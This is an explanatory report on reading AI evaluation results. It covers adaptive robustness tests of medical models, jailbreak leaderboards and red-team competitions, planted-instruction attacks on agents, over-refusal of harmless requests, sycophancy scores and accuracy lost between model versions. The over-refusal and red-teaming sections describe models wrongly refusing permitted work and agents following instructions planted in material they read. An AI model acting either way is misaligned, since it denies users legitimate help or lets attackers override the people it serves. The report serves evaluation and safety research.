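Real items differ in their chance of failure, so fewer of them fail at least once than the formula predicts. Suppose half the items have a 60% chance of failing on each attempt and the other half never fail. The average chance per attempt is still 30%, but five attempts will produce a failure on only 49% of the items instead of 83%.

There is good evidence for such differences between items. *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) used 50 answers from Qwen3-8B to every question on six benchmarks and found that the pattern of answers differed more between questions than between batches of answers to the same question. *GardenBench* (2026) cites a result by Mehta in which software agents succeeded 60% of the time on a single run but only 25% of the time on all of eight runs. If every run of every task had an independent 60% chance of success, the agents would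 have succeeded on all eight runs only about 2% of the time. The failures were evidently concentrated in certain tasks, even though nobody was trying to cause them.

Pan and colleagues also ran a fairness test that shows how separate attempts add up. They changed the patient's identity, language or emotional tone, or added a sentence suggesting a different decision, and counted any change in the model's answer. The added sentence changed 81% of answers, and the other three edits changed about 24% each. On average, 87% of answers changed under at least one of the four edits, slightly less than the 92% expected if their effects were independent.

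The MedQA attempts weren't independent either, because the program avoided tools that had already failed on the same question. Five different tools will probably find more failures than one tool used five times. Some models' failure rates depended little on the limit on rounds. Llama-4-Scout and Gemma-3 often failed in the first round, whereas o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 usually failed only after several changes of strategy. The number of rounds it took to make a model fail is more informative than its final failure rate, since nearly all the models might reach 100% with enough rounds.

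### Does a 94% failure rate mean that a model is unreliable?

*Gaps in the Benchmark* (2026), a news post by MCML, the Munich machine-learning centre where several of the researchers work, calls high exam scores an illusion and says that medical AI "fails in the real world". The study included no real patients or clinics, so it is unclear how much the 94% shows about them.

The main difficulty is that the test starts with only the questions a model answered correctly, so it can detect answers that change from right to wrong but not the reverse. Imagine a model that has an 80% chance of answering any question correctly, whether or not someone rewrites it. It would still fail 20% of its initially correct questions on a second try, and 67% at least once in five more tries. A search that stops at the first wrong answer would record all of these as failures.

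This effect is probably smaller in the MedQA test than in the example. Pan and colleagues set every model except o3 to a temperature of 0, which makes it choose the most probable next token and so give nearly the same answer when a question is repeated. But a neutral rewrite can still change the answer when two options are almost equally probable. A good control would therefore include both unchanged questions and neutral rewrites, with the same five attempts and the same stopping rule.

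The preprint reports no such control. Three repetitions of the whole attack on o3 gave an average failure rate of 77.3%, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points. Pan and colleagues take this as evidence that the failures aren't due to sampling noise. The repetitions show that the total is reproducible, but a total made up of chance errors would be too. For example, someone who tosses five coins a hundred times will get at least one head in about 97 of those tries, and will get a similar number the next day.

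A control that repeats unchanged questions is easy to run. *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs* (2025) had each model answer 60 unchanged cases ten times, then calculated the average worst score among k answers, for k from 1 to 10. The same calculation for MedQA would show how much accuracy a model loses just from keeping the worst of several tries.

Half of the tools also change the correct answer, so they test a new task as well as the old one. An inverted question with five options requires four correct selections, and a model that makes only three gets no credit. If it judged each of the four correctly 90% of the time, independently, it would fail 34% of these questions. Claude's answer about gonorrhoea is compatible with full knowledge of the diagnosis and its cause, because Claude never listed the true explanation as wrong.

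The models also had to reply with letters alone. Reasoning models could still work through the reversed wording before answering, but the others had no room to do so. This may be one reason why three reasoning models, o4-mini, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, had the lowest failure rates.

No physicians answered the rewritten questions under the same conditions, so it's unclear how well a good doctor would do. People also scored lower in Jia and Liang's experiment when only the worst of several results counted. Doctors would presumably miss some inverted questions too, and several of the baiting sentences imitate biases that researchers first described in people. The models would look very bad if the human failure rate were 10%, but a rate of 60% would suggest that the test is hard for anyone.

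Pan and colleagues have reasonable arguments for most of these choices. They keep only correct answers because a model that never knew the medicine can't show whether its knowledge holds up when the wording changes. They rewrite the questions on every run so that developers can't train a model on the altered versions. They use low-plausibility tools such as inversion to test understanding, arguing that a model that understands the medicine should be able to identify the wrong treatments as well as the right one. The more realistic tools cover mistakes that occur in clinics, such as typing errors in measurements.

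The argument from understanding is partly persuasive, since a doctor who could name the best treatment but not the worse ones would worry a patient. But the researchers also suggest that high exam scores may reflect superficial memorization. A model that had only memorized the correct option should fail once that option is removed, yet Claude passed that test in the first round of the gonorrhoea example, before the program inverted the question. New questions on the same medicine, written after the models were trained, would test memorization more directly.

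The 94% is good evidence that these models could rarely withstand five rounds of this adaptive search, but it is little help in estimating how often they give wrong medical answers to people who aren't trying to confuse them.

### Longer replies to health questions

Some of these objections don't apply to the study's other robustness test, which used 192 cases from HealthBench. This benchmark, by OpenAI and 262 physicians, contains open-ended health requests and criteria for judging each reply. The best model, o3, scored only 42% on the 192 cases. For each of the six best models, Pan and colleagues picked a criterion that the model's first reply had met, then changed the request to try to make the model violate it. They used only distraction, bait and impossible values, and they describe the attack as a single round.

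The average failure rate was 76%, and every model's rate exceeded 70%. Neither a five-round limit nor inverted questions can explain these rates, so this is the stronger of the two robustness results. However, the attacking program chose the criterion it judged most vulnerable, so the rates apply to weak points rather than to a typical part of a reply.

Physicians also checked this test more thoroughly, judging between 92% and 97% of the changed requests valid, depending on the tool. Two of them then graded 197 replies and disagreed on only 10. GPT-4.1, which did the grading in the main experiment, matched the final human verdict on 189 of the 197. The scoring is therefore fairly reliable, although this agreement can't show whether the added text caused the failure.

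The printed cases vary a great deal in how much they should worry a doctor:

- A note listed the heart drug metoprolol at 25 mg twice a day, and the attack changed this to 5 g, 200 times as much. The model silently rewrote the dose as 5 mg and found no significant interactions "at these doses". The patient would now have a plausible but wrong dose on record.
- A user in Tromsø asked whether 40 micrograms of vitamin D a day was all right, then mentioned a co-worker's aunt who had become ill from the vitamin because of another disease. Gemini 2.5 Pro advised against starting without seeing a doctor. It failed because it no longer called the dose adequate or gave the upper limit, yet many people would consider this a cautious answer.
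- A user said that an endocrinologist had approved splitting a daily insulin dose in two. Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed and explained why it could work, which the criterion forbids. The model had no way to check the claim, but the doctor treating the patient is a reasonable source of advice about the dose.
- A parent asked for a medical note about a child's ear infection. After the attack added a remark about a neighbour's nephew, o3 invented a description of the child's eardrum.

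The invented eardrum is a serious error, but it has no obvious connection with the nephew. Because o3's replies vary from run to run, it might also make this error in a second reply to the original request. Collecting several replies to each unchanged request would show whether it does. This matters more here than on MedQA because a long reply has many places for errors.

o3 scored highest on the original cases but was no more robust to the attack than the other five models, and the differences among the six were within what chance could produce (p = 0.43). The failure rates would give a hospital little help in choosing between these models, but the metoprolol case is a reason to check how any of them handles doses.

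### Finding a failure and measuring its frequency

One verified example is enough to prove that a failure exists. The metoprolol case shows that at least one strong model could replace an impossible dose with a wrong one without warning the user. If a search finds many similar cases, those cases also show which type of input causes the failure. A search can find rare failures that might not turn up in thousands of random questions. It is also cheap, at $8 to $12 per 100 MedQA questions according to Pan and colleagues.

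To estimate how often users will meet a failure, someone must also know how common each type of input is:

overall failure rate = sum of (share of messages × failure rate for that type)

The table uses invented figures for a health chatbot.

| Type of message | Share of messages | Failure rate | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | 97.0% | 3% | 2.91 points |
| Contains a mistaken medical claim | 2.9% | 40% | 1.16 points |
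| Contains an impossible measurement | 0.1% | 70% | 0.07 points |

The chatbot fails on 4.1% of all messages, but on 70% of one type. If mistaken claims appeared in 20% of messages instead of 2.9%, with fewer ordinary questions, the overall rate would rise to about 10.5%. A search can't measure the shares in the second column. It also tends to overstate the failure rates in the third, because the tester keeps the most damaging version of each message and most users would write a milder one.

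Other headline figures from the DAS study need the same care, and some don't come from adaptive search. The models leaked private information in 86% of 81 scenarios, but these were direct requests that Pan and colleagues wrote to breach privacy rules. The hallucination rate of more than 74% comes from prompts on which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had always failed. Both results show weaknesses, but neither set of prompts is a sample of what doctors or patients ask.

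*Position*, a 2026 paper on whether benchmarks measure readiness for clinical use, argues that developers should use benchmarks to find promising models, not to justify deploying them. It notes that some health systems with high test accuracy have failed in practice, while others with modest scores have brought clear benefits. Similarly, a high induced failure rate can justify a closer look at a model but can't show that patients would be worse off with it.

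A search that finds no failures is also inconclusive, because another tool or a sixth round might find some. To estimate how often the model fails, a hospital could take a random sample of its own records, count how many contain impossible doses or mistaken claims, and have clinicians grade the model's replies to those records. The clinicians could use the search results to decide which errors to look for.

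## Red-team exercises on safety behaviour

In a safety test, the right response to a harmful request is usually a refusal, and the tester records a failure if the model helps. A jailbreak is a technique that gets past a model's refusals or other safeguards. Other safety tests score behaviour such as honesty or flattery, and the tester checks whether the score changes when the wording does.

These outcomes are harder to judge than a wrong answer to the pencil question. A reply can open with a refusal and then give the forbidden information, or sound helpful but contain nothing useful. A grader, usually another language model, decides which replies count as failures.

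### Fixed sets of harmful requests

In the simplest design, the tester prepares a list of harmful requests and counts how many the model refuses. The tester can then repeat the requests with known jailbreaks. MLCommons, an industry consortium, reports the difference between a system's two results as its Resilience Gap. A smaller gap doesn't always mean a safer system. On a hypothetical 100-point safety scale, a system that falls from 95 to 70 has a gap of 25, while one that falls from 40 to 30 has a gap of only 10 but is less safe in both conditions.

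The research nonprofit FAR.AI ran a much larger test of this kind in July 2026. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) combined publicly known techniques into 1,000 random jailbreaks, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500. None of the jailbreaks changed in response to a model's replies. The test used 360 requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. A jailbreak counted as universal if it passed two smaller screening rounds and then succeeded on at least 75% of the requests in one domain.

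The table shows how many universal jailbreaks they found. The cost is their estimate of what an attacker would spend to find one by random search. The $14,000 figure comes from FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

| Model | Random jailbreaks (of 1,000) | Expert's jailbreaks (of 500) | Cost to find one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77.0%) | $58 |
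| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46.2%) | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The expert's jailbreaks succeeded about 12 times as often as random ones against Grok and 26 times as often against Gemini, so the choice of prompts can matter a great deal even when nobody adapts them to the model. Finding no successful jailbreaks also does not rule out a low success rate. If 0.3% of all such random jailbreaks worked against a model, a tester would still have about a 5% chance of finding none in 1,000.

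### Harmless rewordings of a safety test

A safety score is hard to trust if it depends on how the tester happened to word the questions. A small experiment from July 2026 examined whether wording affects scores in 14 models, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to Claude Opus 4.8. Its three tests measured honesty, attempts at persuasion, and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

The experimenters had GPT-4o-mini write 26 variations of each prompt. They arranged the variations in tiers, from the smallest expected effect to the largest. Formatting changes and typos were in the lower tiers, and changes of tone or sentiment were in the higher ones. The experimenters also expected smaller effects on more capable models.

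The results supported neither expectation. Most variations raised the score for some models or tests and lowered it for others. The clearest exception was presenting the question as hypothetical, which consistently increased sycophancy. This framing had less effect on more capable models, though the trend came largely from the weak Llama models at the bottom of the range. In the sycophancy test, nearly every model's score varied more across wordings than across repeats of the original prompt. The evidence for this was weaker in the other two tests.

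The experiment was too small to detect moderate effects in a single model. The honesty and persuasion tests each had two base prompts, with 20 answers to each original and four to each variation, so a comparison was between 40 answers and 8. For a model that fails half the time, the difference would have to reach about 38 percentage points to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level. The lack of a pattern is therefore weak evidence that wording has no systematic effect. It is also debatable whether a hypothetical version of a question is the same question.

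*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) used five prompt templates to measure the values that models express in multiple-choice answers. The scores varied with the wording, but the main finding, that further training amplifies certain values, held under several templates. Changing the labels or order of the options affected the scores more than changing how the prompt framed the question.

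Rewording can also change which model looks better. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) examined a method that searches a model's internal numbers for signs that it recognises a test. Different prompts ranked the models differently, a problem that can be fixed by using more prompts but not by adding test items. Suppose model A is honest in 80% of cases under one wording and 65% under another, while model B is honest in 70% and 75%. Both average 72.5%, but a thousand more items in the first wording would only make A's lead look more certain.

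### People who adapt over many attempts

The first large public exercise took place in August 2023 at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. Participants chose from 21 challenges, which included getting a model to do faulty arithmetic, reveal a hidden credit card number or invent a law. According to the organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, 2,244 people held 17,469 conversations and submitted 6,384 of them as successes, of which graders accepted 2,702.

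Graders accepted 2,702 submissions, which is 42.3% of all submissions (the slides give 45.39%) and 15.5% of all conversations. The 42.3% rate partly measures how well participants judged their own success, because they submitted only conversations they believed had worked. ITPro Today reported that graders accepted 76% of the submissions for faulty maths and 61% of those for false geography, and that participants found it rather hard to make the chatbots break their own rules. It also gave 2,702 as the number of submissions rather than the number accepted.

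A much larger competition in March and April 2025 tested agents, which are language models that can use tools such as email or a shop's ordering system. The company Gray Swan AI ran it with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports almost 2,000 participants, about 1.8 million attempts and more than 62,000 successes against 22 models in 44 scenarios. The failure rate depends on what is counted:

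| Unit | Share with a success |
|---|---|
| Single attempt | 3.4% |
| User session | 12.7% |
| Target behaviour, over the whole competition | 100% |

Participants needed about 29 attempts per success. The prizes partly rewarded the number of successes, which encouraged people to reuse whatever worked, so this figure doesn't measure how often they found a new weakness. Attacks succeeded in 5.7% of sessions in which people addressed the agent directly, compared with 27.1% of those in which they planted instructions in outside material that the agent would read.

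The organisers then selected successful attacks and ran them on 19 models, some of which had not been in the competition. A single query broke between 20% and 60% of the target behaviours, depending on the model. With ten queries, the rate approached 100% for most models. These rates are high partly because every attack in the set had already worked on at least one model.

### The same models under fixed and adaptive tests

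In *aiXamine*, Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) ran the same safety tests on 121 models, with the developers' content filters left on. One test used fixed jailbreaks, and in another a language model rewrote each jailbreak based on the tested model's replies. The table gives scores out of 100, where higher is better. The last column shows how well the models avoided refusing harmless requests.

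| Model | Fixed jailbreaks | Adaptive jailbreaks | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 | 99.5 | 96 | 82.3 |
| GPT-5 | 98.8 | 75 | 87.9 |
| Grok 4.1 | 99.1 | 38 | 88.2 |
| Gemini 3 | 94.9 | 20 | 94.4 |

The four models look almost equally safe on the fixed test, but their scores on the adaptive test span 76 points. Fixed tests can also reveal very large differences, as FAR.AI's did. A list of old, widely known jailbreaks probably shows little about a new model, because developers have had time to train against them.

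Developers publish their safety results in system cards, the documents released with a model. Figures from different developers are rarely comparable. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* notes that companies have described their safeguards in their own terms, usually by comparing a model with its predecessor. A reported rate may also be for either the model alone or the product with its filters. FAR.AI's *Mind the Mitigation Gap* argues that companies should publish results both before and after adding safeguards.

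A strong result in a system card may also cover only the best-defended topics. In a 2025 talk, *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI researcher Xander Davies described a model that took his team about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but only about ten minutes for other harmful requests. He said this is one reason a model can look robust in its system card while people quickly post failures online.

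### How grading and the definition of success move the rate

To check their automated grading, Timm and colleagues had people label 600 replies. The automated system missed 23.6% of the true successes and wrongly counted 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes. If these error rates held everywhere, the measured success rate would be

measured rate = 0.764 × true rate + 0.023 × (1 − true rate)

A true rate of 50% would appear as 39% and one of 1% would appear as 3%, so the same grader would make a vulnerable model look safer than it is and a very robust model look less safe.

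The grader's errors could have a large effect on FAR.AI's counts because of the 75% threshold for calling a jailbreak universal. A jailbreak that worked on 90% of requests would have a measured rate of 69% and wouldn't count. In biology, where the grader missed 33% of successes, even a jailbreak that always worked would score only 67%. Timm and colleagues found ten universal biology jailbreaks for an older model, Grok 4.3, so the grader must miss fewer successes for the strongest jailbreaks. The counts are still more likely to be too low than too high.

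Rewording the grader's instructions is not an easy fix. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared 50 grading prompts and measured how well different models agreed when given the same prompt. Stricter instructions about the output format seemed to improve agreement, but once the analysis accounted for other features of the prompts, the effect shrank by more than half and could have been chance. Graders can also agree and still be wrong, so a sample of human labels remains necessary.

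In the 2025 competition, an automated system gave the first verdict, and human experts reviewed appeals when necessary. Participants had a reason to appeal when the system rejected an attack but not when it wrongly accepted one. The appeals may therefore have corrected more of the errors that made models look safer than of those that made them look less safe.

A higher attempt limit raises the failure rate here, as it did in the medical tests, but a strict definition of a successful attack can lower it. A jailbreak that works on 40% of requests would count as a success under a rule that accepts any harmful reply, but not under FAR.AI's stricter rule.

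### Refusing harmless requests

A model that refused every request would score perfectly on tests of harmful requests but would be useless. Over-refusal means refusing harmless requests, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. Scale AI, a data and evaluation company, designed its FORTRESS benchmark to measure both over-refusal and compliance with harmful requests, because stronger safeguards can increase over-refusal and many benchmarks test only one of the two.

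The four models in the table above that Deniz and colleagues tested rank in exactly opposite orders on harmless requests and adaptive jailbreaks. Across all the models they tested, the correlation between resisting jailbreaks and answering harmless requests was −0.39, so one score accounts for only about 15% of the variation in the other.

Developers can also improve a model's resistance to jailbreaks and its handling of harmless requests at the same time. Claude 3.5 scored 70.5 for resisting jailbreaks, averaged over three tests, and 67.2 on harmless requests. Claude 4.5 scored 98.5 and 82.3. This comparison suggests that over-refusal, which Deniz and colleagues describe as a "safety tax", depends a good deal on how a developer builds the safeguards.

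These scores don't show how often ordinary users are wrongly refused, because several of the test sets consist of harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones. Even a low rate can affect many people, though. For example, if 100 of a million messages are harmful, a model that refuses 95% of harmful messages and 1% of harmless ones would refuse 95 harmful messages and 9,999 harmless ones.

### Is rising effort progress?

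The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested by late 2025, but its researchers consider some safeguards much better than before because they take longer to break. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to jailbreak the first for biological misuse, using a publicly known attack. The second required a new attack and took more than seven hours, about 40 times the effort.

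This is a reasonable way to measure progress. Someone willing to spend an hour would probably have broken the first system and given up on the second. AISI also argues that strong safeguards on the most capable systems can delay widespread misuse, which gives governments and companies time to prepare. The 40-fold figure may understate the improvement, since Davies says his team's methods became more sophisticated over the same period.

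But the figure covers two systems and one heavily defended topic. The UK government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, presents it as an improvement "between model generations", which makes it sound more general than it is. Davies calls the time taken a rough measure. He said in his talk that the latest models from different companies took from 30 minutes to five hours to jailbreak.

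Safeguards don't seem to improve much just because models become more capable. Using attacks from the 2025 competition, AISI found that a model's score on the GPQA science questions explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). It attributes the differences mainly to how much companies invest in defences.

If an expert spends seven hours finding a universal jailbreak and then publishes it, the next person may need only a few minutes to use it. The protection those seven hours provide therefore depends on how soon the developer learns of the jailbreak and fixes it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, write that companies can usually fix jailbreaks they know about, but that researchers lack a safe and reliable way to report them. An attacker can also switch to another model, so a strong safeguard on one system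 protects the public less while a similarly capable system costs $58 to break.

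## Comparisons of model versions: do known failures persist?

When a developer replaces a model with a new version, testers can check whether the old version's failures are still there. They can repeat the exact questions the old version got wrong, ask new questions of the same kind, or search for failures from scratch. A new version can do well on one of these tests and badly on another.

### Three ways to retest a failure

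Repeating the original question shows whether the new version contains a patch, a change that stops the model from failing on that input. Asking new questions that should trigger the same mistake shows whether the failure mode, the recurring pattern behind the original failure, is gone. Searching again without assuming where the failures are can show whether the new version fails on other kinds of input instead.

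Suppose an old version fails the pencil problem when it includes the irrelevant sentence about erasers. It subtracts the four pencils and answers 26 instead of 30. A tester writes 40 variants, such as "A baker has 31 loaves. Six of them are round. He sells 14 and then bakes 20 more. How many loaves does he have?" The accepted answer is 37. The results in the table are invented.

| Test | Old version | New version |
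|---|---|---|
| Original question, asked 20 times | 1 correct | 20 correct |
| 40 variants with an irrelevant detail | 10 correct | 14 correct |
| The same 40 without the detail | 38 correct | 38 correct |
| New search with 100 questions | 45 failures | 30 failures |

The new version passes the original question every time but fails 26 of the 40 variants. It can do the arithmetic, because it solves nearly all of the variants when the irrelevant detail is removed. The number of variants passed rose from 10 to 14, which could easily be chance, so the update fixed the original question but there is no clear sign that it fixed the broader failure. The new search found fewer failures, which suggests that the model improved on the kinds of question the search covered, but not that it handles irrelevant details better.

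A perfect score on the 40 variants would still leave some doubt, because a model that fails 7% of such questions has about a 5% chance of passing them all.

The variants also have to be new. The kiwi problem that Mirzadeh and colleagues used has been public since 2024, so later models may have seen it and its answer during training. Known inputs can also become less effective in safety tests. *All in How You Ask for It* (Takemoto, 2024) found that published attack prompts succeeded on 77.2% of questions with the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, 66.1% with the June version and 51.3% with the November version.

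### Counting the letters in "strawberry"

The best-known failure shared by many models is probably miscounting the letter r in "strawberry". Models receive tokens instead of letters, which makes spelling questions harder than they look.

*Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) reports that the most advanced models now answer the strawberry question correctly when someone asks it directly. Its November 2025 screenshots of ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini show that slight variations still caused errors. Gemini failed when the word had an extra r and the question included a distracting remark in parentheses. The paper also presents screenshots from January 2026 as evidence that developers had trained recent models on the original question.

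These examples suggest that the failures were only partly fixed, but they come from a few deliberate attempts to make the models fail and don't show how often failures occur.

In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), small open models from the Llama 3.2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families scored on letter-counting questions close to the 33% expected from guessing. The Gemma and Qwen models mostly gave the same answer, usually 1, whatever the word was. The Llama models spread their answers almost evenly over the possible counts.

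A retest can be misleading if a model gives the same count whatever the word. If an old version always answered 2 and a new one always answers 3, the new version will correctly answer how many r's are in "strawberry" without counting anything. It will also pass every variant in which the letter occurs three times, so the correct answer needs to differ between variants.

*Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) describes a suitable letter-counting test, which would mix real words with invented strings and balance their lengths and how often the counted letter occurs. The tester would present every item under paired conditions, such as with and without the letters spelled out, and record the exact model version and the tokens it received. A model that succeeds only with the letters spelled out probably has trouble recovering the spelling from the tokens.

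Testers can also make counting tasks longer. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) asked models to count words in a paragraph. The models could reliably count one word but did much worse when counting several at once. One model that did well on shorter versions fell below 40% with three or more words in very long paragraphs, even though one correct answer in five attempts was enough to pass. A retest limited to short inputs would have missed this drop.

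Models may fail the same task for different reasons. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026) gave several open models identical prompts that asked how many items a list contained. The models made different kinds of error, and these changed from one stage of post-training to the next. Post-training is the training that turns a basic text predictor into an assistant. A tester can therefore infer little from one model's success about whether the others have improved.

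None of these studies compares successive versions of a leading model on both the original strawberry question and a balanced set of new questions, so they don't show how much of the improvement extends to other words.

### A new search on each version

Retesting old failures can't reveal a weakness that appeared only with the new version. *PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents ProbeLLM, a program that searches for such weaknesses. It starts with benchmark questions that the model fails, then has another language model write new questions.

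The program alternates between a broad search for new areas of weakness and a local search that tests whether one failure belongs to a pattern. In the broad search, it groups the questions asked so far by topic, shows the question writer one example from each group and requests a question on a different topic. In the local search, it takes one question and changes details such as names or attributes while keeping the topic.

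To choose between them, the program calculates a score for each:

score = share of failures so far + β√(ln N / n)

Here n is the number of questions from that kind of search, N is the total number of questions, and β sets how strongly the program favours the less-used option. Suppose 20 of 40 broad questions and 4 of 10 local ones have caused failures. With β = 0.5, the scores are

broad: 0.50 + 0.5 × √(3.91/40) = 0.66

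local: 0.40 + 0.5 × √(3.91/10) = 0.71

The program chooses the local search despite its lower failure rate, because ten questions are too few to judge it by. It then uses the same formula to choose which earlier question to build on. This method is called Monte Carlo tree search because every new question branches off an earlier one.

The question writer can search the web and run Python programs to work out the accepted answer. GPT-5.2 then compares the model's reply with that answer. Human reviewers judged about 94% of the accepted answers correct and agreed with GPT-5.2's verdicts in every case they checked.

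To find failure modes, the program has GPT-5.2 describe what went wrong in each failure. It converts the question and this description into a list of numbers, so that similar failures lie close together, and looks for dense clusters. A language model then describes each cluster from three typical failures and a few at its edge, each paired with the most similar question that the tested model answered correctly. The correct answers help show where the weakness ends.

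Huang and colleagues ran the search on four models from OpenAI and four from Mistral, using questions based on four benchmarks.

| Model | Release | Error rate under search | Failure clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | March 2023 | 75% | 16 |
| GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | 63% | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 36% | 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 29% | 5 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | September 2023 | 81% | 16 |
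| Mistral 7B | May 2024 | 78% | 20 |
| Ministral 8B | October 2024 | 74% | 19 |
| Ministral 3 8B | December 2025 | 57% | 16 |

Both model families improved, but some clusters of errors persisted across versions. Newer models made similar mistakes on similar questions, though not necessarily the same questions. Other failures shifted to narrow specialties. GPT-5.2, for example, had a separate cluster of errors about hyperfine splitting, a detail in the spectra that chemists use to study molecules with unpaired electrons.

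The drop in OpenAI's number of clusters is weaker evidence than the drop in its error rate. Huang and colleagues suggest that newer models are eliminating entire categories of weakness, but fewer failures also leave fewer points to cluster. With 100 questions per benchmark, GPT-3.5 would have had about 300 failures, or 19 per cluster, and GPT-5.2 about 115, or 23 per cluster, so the number of clusters fell roughly in proportion to the number of failures. Mistral's error rate dropped by 24 points, but it ended with as many clusters as it started with. For five models in another part of the study, between 32% and 51% of failures belonged to no cluster, so a count of clusters leaves out many of a model's mistakes.

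### Comparing searches that adapt to each model

The program chose each question based on the model's earlier answers, so GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.2 didn't answer the same questions. Both searches started from the same benchmarks and made the same number of attempts, so the error rates fairly compare how easily the search finds failures in each model. They don't show how much better GPT-5.2 would do on a fixed set of questions.

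The difference on fixed questions could well be larger than 46 points. A search moves towards questions that the tested model tends to get wrong, so a stronger model tends to get harder questions. A model that fails 29% of these could still fail very few of the questions that GPT-3.5 failed.

The result also depends on which model writes the questions. GPT-5.2 had an error rate of 32% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote them and 46% when Llama 3.3-70B did, with 10 clusters in both cases. The number of clusters doubled even when the error rate barely changed. The higher error rate with Llama is surprising, since it is the weaker of the two writers. Llama may have found more real weaknesses, or it may have supplied more wrong answers.

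If 6% of the accepted answers are wrong and each one counts as a failure, these failures make up about a fifth of GPT-5.2's errors but less than a tenth of GPT-3.5's.

Chance seems to affect the averages less than the results on single benchmarks. GPT-4o mini appears in two of the study's comparisons, and its error rates on one benchmark differed by 11 points, but its average error rates over the same four benchmarks were 65.5% and 62.5%. The 46-point difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.2 is far too large to come from variation of this size.

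Testers could learn more by running the search on each version and then giving both versions all the questions from both searches. The table shows two possible results, assuming each search produces 100 questions.

| Possible result | Questions from the search on | Old version's errors | New version's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old weaknesses remain | Old version | 60 | 25 |
| | New version | 55 | 35 |
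| Failures have moved | Old version | 60 | 25 |
| | New version | 15 | 35 |

The new version's error count alone can't show whether its weaknesses are old or new, so the old version should also be tested on the questions found by searching for the new version's failures. If the old version fails even more of these questions than the new one, most of the remaining weaknesses are probably old. If the old version can answer most of them, the update has probably introduced new weaknesses. Some of the difference between versions would still come from selection, because each search favours questions that its own target happens to fail, so the testers should ask every question again before counting the errors.

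### Correct answers that an update loses

A list of known failures leaves out the questions that the old version answered correctly. An update can turn some of these answers wrong, much as added text can, and deliberate repairs sometimes do so too. The negative flip rate measures this loss:

negative flip rate = questions that went from right to wrong / questions the old version got right

In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (August 2026), Sheng and Lu measured regressions on individual test items for five updates to small open-weight models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. They used six benchmarks, including MBPP, a set of short programming tasks. Average accuracy rose in 29 of the 30 comparisons.

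| Benchmark | Lowest negative flip rate | Highest negative flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 24.7% (Gemma 1.1 to 2) | 29.3% (Qwen 2.5 to 3) |
| GPQA | 29.4% (Llama 3 to 3.1) | 47.2% (Gemma 1.1 to 2) |
| GSM8K | 2.6% (Qwen 2.5 to 3) | 23.6% (Mistral 0.2 to 0.3) |
| MATH | 5.2% (Qwen 2.5 to 3) | 55.2% (Mistral 0.2 to 0.3) |
| HumanEval | 10.4% (Qwen 2 to 2.5) | 25.4% (Gemma 1.1 to 2) |
| MBPP | 10.1% (Llama 3 to 3.1) | 14.0% (Mistral 0.2 to 0.3) |

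A small gain in average accuracy can hide large changes in which questions a model answers correctly. From Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3, accuracy on 3,000 MMLU-Pro questions rose by only 2.1 points, but correctness changed on more than a quarter of them. Qwen 3 missed 365 of the 1,245 questions that Qwen 2.5 had answered correctly, and correctly answered 428 that Qwen 2.5 had missed.

In one GSM8K problem, a teacher has 5 classes each weekday and 8 on Saturday. Each class has 15 students, who each pay $15. Qwen 2.5 correctly calculated her weekly income as $7,425, but Qwen 3 answered $2,925. That is the income from 13 classes, so Qwen 3 apparently counted the weekday classes once instead of five times.

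Lucky guesses probably account for many of the losses on multiple-choice tests. If Qwen 2.5 answered some MMLU-Pro questions reliably and picked at random from ten options on the rest, its score of 41.5% would consist of 35% answered reliably and 6.5% guessed correctly. A new version that guessed again on those questions would lose nine-tenths of the lucky answers, which alone would produce a negative flip rate of 14%, about half of the measured rate.

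The old versions' confidence supports this explanation. On MMLU-Pro, the old version's confidence was lower for a lost answer than for a retained one 74% to 84% of the time, depending on the update. On HumanEval, the figure was 44% to 64%, so low confidence was a poor guide to which programs would stop working. The HumanEval figures are uncertain because each update lost only 10 to 17 correct answers.

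The models always chose the most probable next token, so a tiny change in a model could flip an answer that was barely ahead of another. Sheng and Lu mention Cacioli's argument that sampling several answers per question measures change more reliably than a single answer does. They tested only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and switched off Qwen 3's reasoning mode, so larger reasoning models may lose fewer correct answers.

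In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (October 2026), Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab had successive versions of commercial models judge how well passages answered search queries. A judgment was correct if it matched a human rating on a scale from 0 to 3. The study used two fixed prompts, a direct one called UMBRELA and one called EXAM, which has the model grade a passage against a list of questions.

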